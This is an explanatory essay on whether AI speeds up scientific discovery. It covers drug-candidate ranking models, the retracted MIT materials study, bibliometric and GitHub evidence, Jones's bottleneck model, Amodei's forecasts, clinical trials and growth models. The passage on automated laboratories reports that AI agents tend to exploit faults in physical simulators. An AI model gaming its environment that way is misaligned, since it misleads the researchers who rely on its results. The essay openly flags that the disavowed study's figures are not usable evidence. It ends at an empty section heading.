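Chemists looking for a drug can imagine far more molecules than anyone could test. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model AI as a way of deciding which to test first. A predictor, which could be a theory, a chemist's intuition or a neural network, gives each candidate a probability of success. The innovator tests the candidates one at a time, starting with the most promising, and stops at the first success or when the next test would cost more than it is likely to earn. If the candidates' chances are *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the probability that *n* tests produce a success is

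1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *qₙ*).

Suppose a company can afford to test five molecules and stops as soon as one works. Its chemists, relying on intuition, choose candidates that each have a 10 per cent chance of working. All five fail with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the company has a 41 per cent chance of finding a drug. An AI model then ranks a larger set of molecules, and its top five have chances of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. These all fail with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.29, so the same budget now gives a 71 per cent chance of success. The company also runs fewer tests, 2.7 on average instead of 4.1.

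The fifth test isn't worth running, since a 5 per cent chance of $1 million is worth only $50,000. If the company stops after four, its chance of success is still 70 per cent and its expected profit is about $509,000, compared with $82,000 without AI.

Better predictions do not always lead to more inventions. If the AI had found one candidate with a 40 per cent chance and shown that the others had almost no chance, the company would test only that one. Its expected profit would rise to $320,000, but its chance of finding a drug would fall from 41 to 40 per cent. It could spend the savings on another disease, so the number of new drugs overall might still rise.

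The basic model assumes that the predicted probabilities are right, that no bad candidate ever passes a test, and that predictions are useless without tests. Agrawal and colleagues warn that AI's gains may not materialise without heavy investment in testing. If each test takes a year, the company can test all five candidates at once and have its answer in a year, but it always pays the full $400,000. Testing them one at a time is usually cheaper but could take five years. Faster tests therefore help most when a laboratory works in sequence, which is one argument for robotic laboratories like the A-Lab, where each result guides the next experiment.

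A laboratory could test this model by giving AI to some of its scientists and not to others. If the model is right, the scientists with AI should get more successes from the same number of tests.

### The study that MIT disavowed

In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024), then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed to have results from an experiment of this kind. A large American company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in waves chosen at random. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and the number of product prototypes using the new materials reportedly rose by 17 per cent. Toner-Rodgers also claimed that the best scientists gained far more than the weakest.

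None of these figures can be used as evidence. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper for their guidance, had reported their own concerns and said that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law and its own policy, so the public does not know exactly what was wrong.

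Acemoglu and Autor spoke out because the paper was already affecting projections of what AI would do for science. The Decoder and *Nature* had both covered it. Its figures still appear in older articles and in newer ones that rely on them, so any claim that AI helps industrial scientists discover 44 per cent more materials may come from this paper and is worth checking.

Toner-Rodgers had presented the paper as the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real-world research and development. Such evidence still seems to be largely missing for companies' laboratories, though MIT's statement is not evidence that AI fails to help them.

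### More papers, closer together

There is much more evidence on scientists in general, but most of it is correlational. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, from 1980 onward. They trained a language model to recognise AI-based research from titles and abstracts, and checked its labels against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 per cent. "AI" here includes older statistical techniques such as support vector machines, so the results mostly concern conventional machine learning rather than chatbots or agents.

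Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. Teams that used AI averaged about two junior members, compared with nearly three on other teams. These teams may have used AI for some of the work juniors would have done, or computational projects may need fewer people than laboratory ones.

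Hao and colleagues still found the gaps in output when they compared scientists with similar early careers, and they conclude that AI itself contributed. The comparison makes that more likely, but it can't rule out that scientists take up AI when they win a large grant or join a well-equipped laboratory, either of which would raise their output anyway. AI use is also visible only in published papers, so scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted as users. If AI papers were distributed at random, a scientist with 10 papers would have about a 7 per cent chance of having written at least one, and a scientist with 30 papers about a 20 per cent chance. If one such paper is enough to count as a user, users would look more productive even if AI did nothing for them.

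To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew samples of AI papers and other papers, and measured how wide a region each sample covered. The region was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers overall, and it was smaller in more than 70 per cent of sub-fields. The amount of available data helped explain where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity or funding explained little.

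The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1 per cent of the total, so it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. The abstracts of AI papers also describe similar methods, which could make their subjects look closer together than they are. But if scientists keep moving to wherever data are plentiful, the narrowing could become important as AI spreads.

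Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reach a more favourable result with a different measure. They compared AI papers with a random sample of other research from 2004 to 2024, more than a million papers in all, and scored each paper on novelty and citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth, a large difference given that only 10% of all papers can be.

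The kind of novelty varied with how researchers used AI. Those who applied an existing AI model to their own subject were especially likely to combine earlier knowledge in unusual ways. Those who modified the model to suit their problem did relatively better at introducing new terms, which Ding and colleagues treat as a sign of new concepts. Unusual combinations are easier to achieve than they sound. A geologist who applies a standard image-recognition network to rock samples has combined two fields that rarely meet, even if the paper tells other geologists nothing new. Like Hao and colleagues, Ding and colleagues found associations, which could arise because ambitious researchers are more willing to try AI.

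The two results are compatible. If a hundred teams apply neural networks to the same large collection of galaxy images, each paper may combine ideas that were rarely combined in the past, while the papers together cover a very narrow range of topics.

However, AI does not always concentrate research. Hill and Stein's comparison of proteins suggests that AlphaFold drew biologists towards proteins with no experimental structure, and this comparison is closer to causal evidence than the associations above. Scientists who use AI may therefore crowd into well-documented areas when they depend on existing data, but spread out when an AI system supplies the missing data.

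### What is known about companies

Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't raises the same difficulty as comparing scientists. Large, profitable firms can afford both AI specialists and more research, so they would probably file more patents anyway. Studies of the pharmaceutical industry are more informative because they examine where AI helps most. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises work by Lou and Wu and by Tranchero, which found that AI speeds up drug discovery, especially for moderately novel drugs and in companies with deep knowledge of the field.

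Both patterns fit the model of ranked candidates. AI has few past examples to learn from when a drug is very unusual, and chemists may already rank candidates well when a drug is very familiar. Companies that know the field well can discard the AI's false positives before paying to test them.

Bazzichi and colleagues give a theoretical reason why AI might not make companies more adventurous. AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which favours radical inventions. But it also helps competitors, so each invention earns monopoly profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. In their model, companies aim for more radical inventions when AI does a small share of research tasks. When it does a large share, under some conditions they return to incremental inventions, which are smaller but more frequent. This prediction depends on the model's assumptions, and testing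 it would require measuring how radical each company's inventions are as well as how many it makes.

### From code to software that people use

Researchers can follow AI's effect furthest in software, because programmers record nearly every step of their work. They save related changes together as a "commit", submit finished work for others to review in a "pull request", and package a version for users as a "release". In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. These were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents, which complete a task alone and submit the result.

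The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each kind of tool:

| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

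Adding up the three generations gives a rise of about 180 per cent in commits and 50 per cent in projects. Releases rise by 30 per cent, with no contribution from autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline from top to bottom to the work people still have to do at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what is ready to publish. Agents may also write wordier code, which would inflate the first row but would not explain why commits rise so much more than releases.

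These estimates are observational, but Demirer and colleagues did more to isolate cause than the studies of papers could. Developers often try a new tool just before a busy period, when they would have written more code anyway. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were secretly using AI. They also ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23 per cent after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if that whole rise were bias, most of the 109 per cent rise for interactive agents would remain.

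The 180 per cent headline figure still overstates the growth in total code, because it averages each developer's percentage change, giving occasional programmers the same weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but the total rises by only 11 per cent. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active.

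Other studies have found smaller effects. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) tracked 160,097 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States and raised quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. That figure averages over all developers, including those who hardly use AI, but this may not explain the whole difference. Demirer and colleagues also cite randomised trials, which are better evidence of cause. In trials by Cui and colleagues, autocomplete raised output by roughly 26 per cent, not far from the 36 per cent in the table. But Becker and colleagues found that agents from early 2025 made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive.

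The figure for releases is less reliable than the one for commits. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before they adopted a tool, so Demirer and colleagues had to exclude them from this figure. The increase in releases also varied by product, from 29 per cent among users of Anthropic's Claude Code to almost nothing among users of GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may attract more skilled programmers.

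App store data help show whether the extra software is reaching users. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser also more than doubled, and the number of new Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline. But Demirer and colleagues found that the total ratings or downloads each month's new apps attracted in their first three months were flat or falling in all three stores.

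The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the additional apps do not serve even small groups of users with unusual needs. That conclusion seems too strong, because the number of apps that reach ten ratings can rise even as their share falls. When 21 per cent of 40,000 new apps reached ten ratings, that was 8,400 apps. If 14 per cent of 100,000 now do so, that is 14,000. Some people may have found an app that suits them better, even though total use has not grown.

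It is also unclear why total use has stayed flat. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. The agents are also recent, and an app can take more than three months to reach its audience. App stores leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

### Would other fields look like software?

Most of AI's gain in coding disappeared before release, even though programmers can test code within seconds and publish it almost for free. A new drug or alloy faces much slower and more expensive steps after the design stage, so even less of the gain from AI might reach the market.

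The outcome could be different for two reasons, the first of which is demand. Few people were waiting for another 50,000 apps a month, whereas patients with an untreatable disease would take an effective drug as soon as their doctors could prescribe it. Less of the gain may therefore be lost at the last stage in medicine than in an app store.

The other reason is that AI can improve the choice of candidates as well as increase their number, whereas coding agents mainly produce more code, which people then have to review. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, AI picks better candidates for the same number of tests. If the 40 per cent success rate of AI-derived drugs in Phase 2 held up and nothing else changed, the same number of Phase 2 trials would bring about 38 per cent more drugs to market than at the historical rate. The success rate in trials is therefore a better early sign of progress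 than the number of molecules AI has designed.

Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply to other fields, since generative AI has advanced furthest in software. The pattern of large gains early on and smaller ones later is more likely to hold elsewhere than any of the percentages.

### What papers and patents leave out

A patent gives its owner a legal right over an invention, even if no one makes or uses it. Companies keep some of their most valuable inventions secret, as Google does with much of its chip design. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and a drug may take another decade to reach patients, so the inventions of 2026 barely appear in today's statistics.

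Work that applies established knowledge is even harder to detect in measures of innovation. The monsoon forecasts that reached 38 million Indian farmers count as a handful of papers, as would a project that nobody outside the field used. The discovery that an existing arthritis pill could treat COVID-19 added no new molecule to any database.

Citations show that other researchers found a paper worth mentioning, which is some evidence of quality but not of an outcome. AI may also be making these counts less informative. Publishing a paper that took months to write at least showed that somebody thought the work was worth the effort. Language models reduce that effort, so the same number of papers may now represent less research. Ding and colleagues cite evidence of something similar in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where proposals written with AI were more likely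 to win funding but less distinct from earlier research.

Neither papers nor patents record the failures that AI helps people avoid. The drug company in the example above ran fewer tests because its AI ranked the candidates well. This saved money and time, and perhaps spared some laboratory animals, but the company's patent count would show at most one new molecule, just as it would if its chemists had found the molecule by luck.

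## Why does faster invention not speed up progress in proportion?

Finding a new medicine is only one of the steps that bring it to patients, and AI does little to shorten some of the others. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six more to test and get approved. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the whole programme takes seven years instead of ten. Discovery is then four times as fast, but the programme is only 1.43 times as fast (10 ÷ 7). Even if discovery took no time, testing and approval would still take six years, so the programme could be at most 1.67 times as fast (10 ÷ 6).

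Testing takes longer than six years for many real drugs. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a new molecule as only the starting point for clinical testing that can last a decade. Approval alone took about three years after the Phase 3 trial for the COVID-19 pill mprosevir, so a faster AI model would have made almost no difference to patients.

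A laboratory that finds molecules four times as fast could also start four times as many programmes, but it would need the capacity to test them. Suppose a company's chemists find two good molecules a year and its clinics can test two. If the chemists start finding eight, the clinics can still test only two. Testing is now the bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the others become. The company can pay for more trials, or it can use AI to pick the best two of the eight, though this second option helps only if the AI can identify them.

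### A model of research with bottlenecks

Benjamin F. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends this reasoning to any field of research. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, starts with something people want to improve, *Z*, which could be a factory's productivity or how long people live with heart disease. The rate at which it improves is

*Ż* = *ζZ*ᵠ [∫₀¹ *r*(*j*)ᶿ d*j*]¹ᐟᶿ.

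Here *j* runs over all the tasks in the research, *r*(*j*) is how much of each task gets done, and *ζ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* determines whether progress makes further progress easier or harder. The bottleneck parameter, *θ*, determines how far the weakest tasks hold back the rest. If *θ* is 1, the bracket is an ordinary average, and excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. If *θ* is −1, the bracket is a harmonic mean, which low values dominate. For example, if two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean stays just below 2.

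Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do a share *γ* of the tasks, and people do the rest. Output on each task depends on how much the laboratory spends on it and how productive the machine or person is. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. AI can help by becoming better at the tasks machines already do, or by taking over tasks from people.

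When *θ* is −1, the model behaves like a project whose tasks are done one after another, with each task's share of the time equal to its share of the budget. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets the machines' share at one-third. In a nine-year project, the machine tasks would take three years and the human tasks six. If the machines became infinitely good, their tasks would take no time and cost nothing. The laboratory could then spend its whole budget on people, 1.5 times as much as before, and they would finish in four years instead of six. Better machines can therefore make the project at most 2.25 times as fast (9 ÷ 4).

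Most of this gain comes early. By the same formula, machines ten times as good make research 1.68 times as fast, and machines 100 times as good make it 2.04 times as fast. AI alone could not reach the limit of 2.25, because the machines' third of the budget includes buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI does only half of the non-human tasks, even infinite intelligence raises the rate of progress by just 44 per cent.

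The ceiling rises steeply when AI also takes over human work:

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up | Time for the nine-year project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 4 years |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 years 3 months |
| 50% | 9 times | 1 year |
| 90% | 225 times | 15 days |

These ceilings assume infinitely productive machines, and the ceiling of 225 in the last row is hard to believe. The tasks left to people would have taken about seven months at the old level of spending. Finishing them in 15 days assumes that spending 15 times as much makes the work 15 times as fast, but hiring 15 times as many people rarely does that. The ceiling also assumes that every microscope and particle accelerator becomes infinitely productive. If half of the machine spending goes on equipment that AI can't improve, the same arithmetic gives a ceiling of about 18.

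Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the acceleration that came with the Industrial Revolution. With *θ* at −1, AI cannot do this until it takes over about half of the human tasks. At 60 per cent, machines must also become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but at 80 per cent a tenfold improvement is enough. A system that does most of a researcher's job fairly well can therefore speed up research more than one that does a small part of it perfectly.

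The same AI system could have very different effects in different fields. Pure mathematics is mostly reasoning, so AI could in principle do nearly all of it. A particle physicist also needs measurements from an accelerator that takes years to build, and a drug developer needs patients for trials. Jones expects enormous gains in fields that rely mostly on reasoning, and possibly modest gains in fields that also need experiments or trials. Software development relies mostly on reasoning, but the GitHub data showed that AI tools still raised releases far less than commits.

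### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The results depend heavily on *θ*. If only the weakest task counted, infinitely good machines doing their current tasks would make research at most 1.5 times as fast. That ceiling rises to 2.25 times when *θ* is −1, about 3.4 times when it is −0.5 and about 86 times when it is −0.1, and there is no ceiling when it is zero.

Jones's value of −1 comes from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They compared the impact of papers and patents with the records of the people who produced them, and estimated how team members' abilities combine. A team's results depended more on its weaker members than on its strongest. Their estimate of *θ* was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one.

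That study varied the people on a team, not the machines they used. Jones argues that the same principle applies, but a weak colleague and a slow experiment may hold research back in different ways. A strong colleague can sometimes redo a weak one's calculations, but reasoning can't replace a clinical trial. Bottlenecks could therefore be stronger than the study suggests where research depends mostly on experiments, and weaker where AI can check and repair other people's work.

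Jones also offers evidence from past machines. Inverting one of the large matrices that economists use in statistics would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly that much, because somebody still has to think of a good question and find data that could answer it. Telescopes and microscopes also improved vastly on the human eye. These cases show that a huge gain on one task need not bring a huge gain overall. But none of these machines could do many tasks at once, so they are weaker evidence about one that can.

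AI benchmarks can hide bottlenecks because they usually report the average share of questions a model gets right. A model can have a high average and still fail at a step the whole project depends on, just as one bad part can destroy a rocket. If a design needs ten steps and a model gets each right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes all ten only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Jones proposes breaking research projects into tasks, measuring people and AI on each one, and varying the inputs in experiments to estimate *θ* directly. He suggests PaperBench, a test that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 gradable tasks, as a possible starting point.

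### What the model holds fixed

The model treats wages and the price of machines as fixed. That is reasonable for a single laboratory, and perhaps for research as a whole, which makes up only about 3 per cent of the economy. But if every laboratory used its savings to hire more people for the tasks AI can't do, those people's wages would rise and each laboratory could afford fewer of them. On the other hand, the model also leaves out the bigger budgets that research would attract if its returns rose.

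It also assumes that spending more on a task always gets more of it done. A clinic can recruit patients faster with more money, but if the trial has to follow each patient for a year, money can't shorten that year. In the nine-year project, infinitely good machines would save three years, and the extra money for people would save another two. If the remaining tasks are mostly waiting, the project saves only the three years from better machines, and the maximum speedup falls from 2.25 times to 1.5 times.

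Another simplification makes the model underestimate progress. It assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a better idea may need fewer experiments. The drug company that used AI to rank its candidates, for example, needed fewer tests to find a drug. This eased the testing bottleneck even though each test took as long as before.

All these speed-ups apply at the moment when AI improves, and later effects depend on *φ*. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, a burst of progress uses up the easier ideas and the gain shrinks. For anything that usually grows by a steady percentage, such as national income or the number of transistors on a chip, the boost to the growth rate fades whenever *φ* is below 1. Jones cites evidence that *φ* is below 1 for both.

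### Amodei's case for high returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force with too few planes gains nothing from extra pilots. Similarly, shortages of data, time for physical experiments, and willingness to change laws and habits can limit what extra intelligence achieves, though Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many such bottlenecks. Some systems are also too chaotic to predict, and no amount of intelligence can change the laws of physics.

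He nevertheless predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. He has in mind millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Each copy would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and be able to plan experiments, invent methods and direct laboratory work as well as analyse data.

The prediction rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks they could be made at least ten times as often if there were many more researchers with the talent to make them. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came from small projects that few people believed in, so money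 was not the main constraint. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

His main example of a discovery that could have come sooner is CRISPR, which adapts a natural defence that bacteria use against viruses. Biologists first saw the repeated DNA sequences involved in the 1980s, and about 25 years passed before anyone turned them into a gene-editing tool. Only part of that delay was a failure of imagination. In 2005 researchers recognised the sequences as a likely defence by comparing them with viral DNA in databases, and AI might make that kind of connection earlier. But the databases had to contain the viral DNA first, and confirming the idea in 2007 took experiments with living bacteria. Scientists who make one great discovery also get more money, better equipment and their choice of students, which weakens the argument from repeated success.

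How much the tools would speed up overall progress depends on how they combine with other work. Suppose they account for half of progress and come ten times as often. If the contributions of tools and other work simply add up, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). If every advance needs a tool and then an equally long period of other work at the old pace, progress becomes only 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.55). Amodei thinks nearly everything else in biology follows from the tools, which would bring the figure closer to ten. Jones's estimates of *θ* point towards the lower figure.

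Amodei's best reply to the bottleneck argument is that new tools change the bottlenecks. For example, a method for testing in a dish what used to require live animals removes a slow step. He expects bottlenecks to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but to matter less as it is used to get around more of them. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader thinks he concedes too much and doubts that anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck can't be sped up. That doubt is justified, but any way around a bottleneck still has to be found, built and tested.

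### Could better drugs make trials faster?

Amodei says clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to tell whether they work at all. Smaller effects do take more patients to detect. Suppose 10 per cent of untreated patients die within a year. A trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that lowers this to 9 per cent, at the usual standard of significance. If the drug lowers it to 5 per cent, the trial needs only about 430 in each group. AI that found much more effective drugs would therefore also make trials smaller.

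Amodei gives the example of the messenger-RNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in about nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough, and that about a year from start to finish is realistic for very effective drugs. But the vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching the virus that a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon appeared. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia has to continue until people in the untreated group begin to develop it. Amodei recognises this problem with drugs against ageing, and hopes for chemical markers that would show early whether a treatment is working. Researchers would first have to validate such markers, which also takes long studies.

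The need to rule out rare side effects also sets a minimum size for trials. To be 95 per cent sure that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients with no cases. That number is the same however well the drug works, although a dying patient may reasonably accept more uncertainty than a healthy one.

Drug development grew more expensive even as computers got better at designing molecules and robots got better at screening them. Tomašev and colleagues cite "Eroom's law" (Moore's law spelled backwards), the finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug doubled roughly every nine years. The trend seems to have stopped around 2010, but at a very high level. One estimate is $2.6 billion per new drug, including the cost of capital. Costs rose partly because a new drug has to improve on a growing number of good old ones. Its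 advantage is therefore likely to be small, and small advantages need large trials to detect.

More personalised medicine could make recruitment even harder. If AI divides one disease into ten types and finds a drug for each, every trial can recruit from only a tenth of the patients. Tomašev and colleagues think AI could help find and keep volunteers but can't remove obstacles such as distrust of researchers or distance from a clinic.

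Better instruments can make testing cheaper. They have cut the cost of sequencing a human genome by several orders of magnitude, which is the best evidence for Amodei's view that the right tool can remove a bottleneck. Clinical trials are harder to improve this way, because much of their cost comes from people's time and the need to monitor participants' health.

### Automated laboratories and simulation

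Robots can increase the number of experiments more easily than they can shorten each one. A machine that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a technician on a 40-hour week. But cells take as long to grow in an automated lab as in a manual one.

The benefit of adding robots to a laboratory depends on how many experiments have to wait for earlier results. If a laboratory has 100 robots and 100 independent experiments that take three days each, it can finish them all in three days. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, they take 300 days however many robots there are. If the laboratory runs five rounds of 20 and plans each round from the results so far, it finishes in 15 days. Better predictions from AI can reduce the number of rounds, and this is where combining AI with robots helps most.

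Bazzichi and colleagues describe a "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which scientists who use similar AI tools converge on the same ideas and duplicate one another's work. A million copies of one model working at once might do this far more than a million people with different training would. Automated laboratories also need to interpret their results correctly. The A-Lab's software misidentified many of the materials it had made, so running the lab faster without fixing the software would have produced more mistakes.

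A simulator can replace some experiments when it captures everything that matters, as it can with digital circuits. Most physical simulators are cruder, and AI agents are particularly good at exploiting their faults, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to screen candidates before experiments rather than to replace the experiments.

Existing data have a similar limit. Hospital records might show that patients who take a certain drug live longer, but doctors may give it mainly to patients who are already healthier. AI can search millions of records for such patterns and discard many bad ideas with little effort. To find out whether the drug itself helps, researchers usually still have to give it to a randomly chosen group of patients.

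### Weak links in the whole economy

Faster research in one field may do little for the economy if other fields stay slow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As some goods become very cheap, people spend most of their money on things whose production has hardly improved, such as childcare or live music, and overall growth comes to depend on those. Research also has bottlenecks of its own, and Benjamin Jones calls the combination a "double bottleneck".

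People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, as Charles I. Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future*. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold the others back. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on his essay.

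In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much output rises when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*), where *σ* measures how easily some tasks can stand in for others. A *σ* of 0.5 corresponds to a *θ* of −1. Jones and Tonetti mostly use a *σ* of 0.3, which means stronger bottlenecks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent if *σ* is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if it is 0.3.

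They also consider what would happen if AI did half of all work, by wages, with infinite productivity. That half accounts for about a third of the economy, and at a *σ* of 0.3 the formula gives a rise in output of only about 19 per cent. But the calculation holds everything else fixed, including what the displaced workers do. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a rise of about 48 per cent. The gain is still small for infinite productivity in half of all work, and its size depends heavily on whether people can move to the work that is still scarce.

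Automating new tasks seems historically to have contributed more to productivity growth than improving machines at tasks they already did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing kinds of machines kept improving, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 per cent lower. This supports the same conclusion as Benjamin Jones's table, but for a whole economy instead of a laboratory.

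An unusual weakness of their estimate is that it relies on ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and date their automation, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". In their main results, machines in the private business sector improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's dates imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

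### Can growth accelerate despite bottlenecks?

The calculations above keep the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas lead to more automation, which raises output and pays for more new ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

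In a simulation where machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the result means that growth keeps getting faster until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy, stops it. The simulation also starts ahead of the real economy, with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, about twice the usual rate.

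Whether growth eventually explodes in this model depends on a number, *Φ*, that measures how strongly each round of progress feeds the next. If *Φ* is above 1, growth speeds up without limit. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there, it is roughly

*Φ* ≈ (0.5% + 1.43*x*) ÷ 3%,

where 0.5 per cent is how fast people improve at their tasks each year, 3 per cent is the economy's initial growth rate and *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. An *x* of 1.7 per cent, the historical pace, makes *Φ* about 0.98, and the computer industry's 4 per cent makes it about 2.07. The historical economy is thus very close to the threshold, which it would cross at an *x* of 1.75 per cent. Crossing it by so little would make no visible difference for decades. The pace matters more: at a constant 1.7 per cent a year, machines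 take about 40 years to take over half of the remaining human tasks, and at 4 per cent they take about 17.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth could instead explode. In their model, advances in one field of research make other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, this happens within six years once AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if machines take over tasks fast enough.

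That condition also separates the two simulations by Jones and Tonetti, so the models differ less in how bottlenecks work than in how quickly they disappear. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces the dispute mainly to how seriously economists take weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than even Jones and Tonetti's fastest case allows. Past data cannot settle the dispute, since AI might take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. But a forecast of six years requires robots, factories and regulators to keep up with software, which they have not done so far.

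Even if AI did all research, that might not be enough to transform the economy, because people or machines would still have to build what was invented. In a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines did all of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up that transformation.

AI could matter a great deal even if it raises growth only modestly. Benjamin Jones considers a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, roughly the 44 per cent increase in his more modest example. After 150 years, living standards would be nearly 50 times as high as today at the higher rate, compared with about 15 times at the lower rate.

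## In which fields would faster invention be worth most?

Faster invention would probably be worth most in health, because one good treatment can give millions of people more years of healthy life. Clinical trials would delay much of that gain, however. Crop research has an unusually good record of helping poor people. In energy, the case for new inventions has weakened a little as more of the necessary technologies have reached the market. Nobody has measured how much sooner AI would bring inventions in each field, so any ranking depends partly on judgement.

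### What it is worth to have an invention sooner

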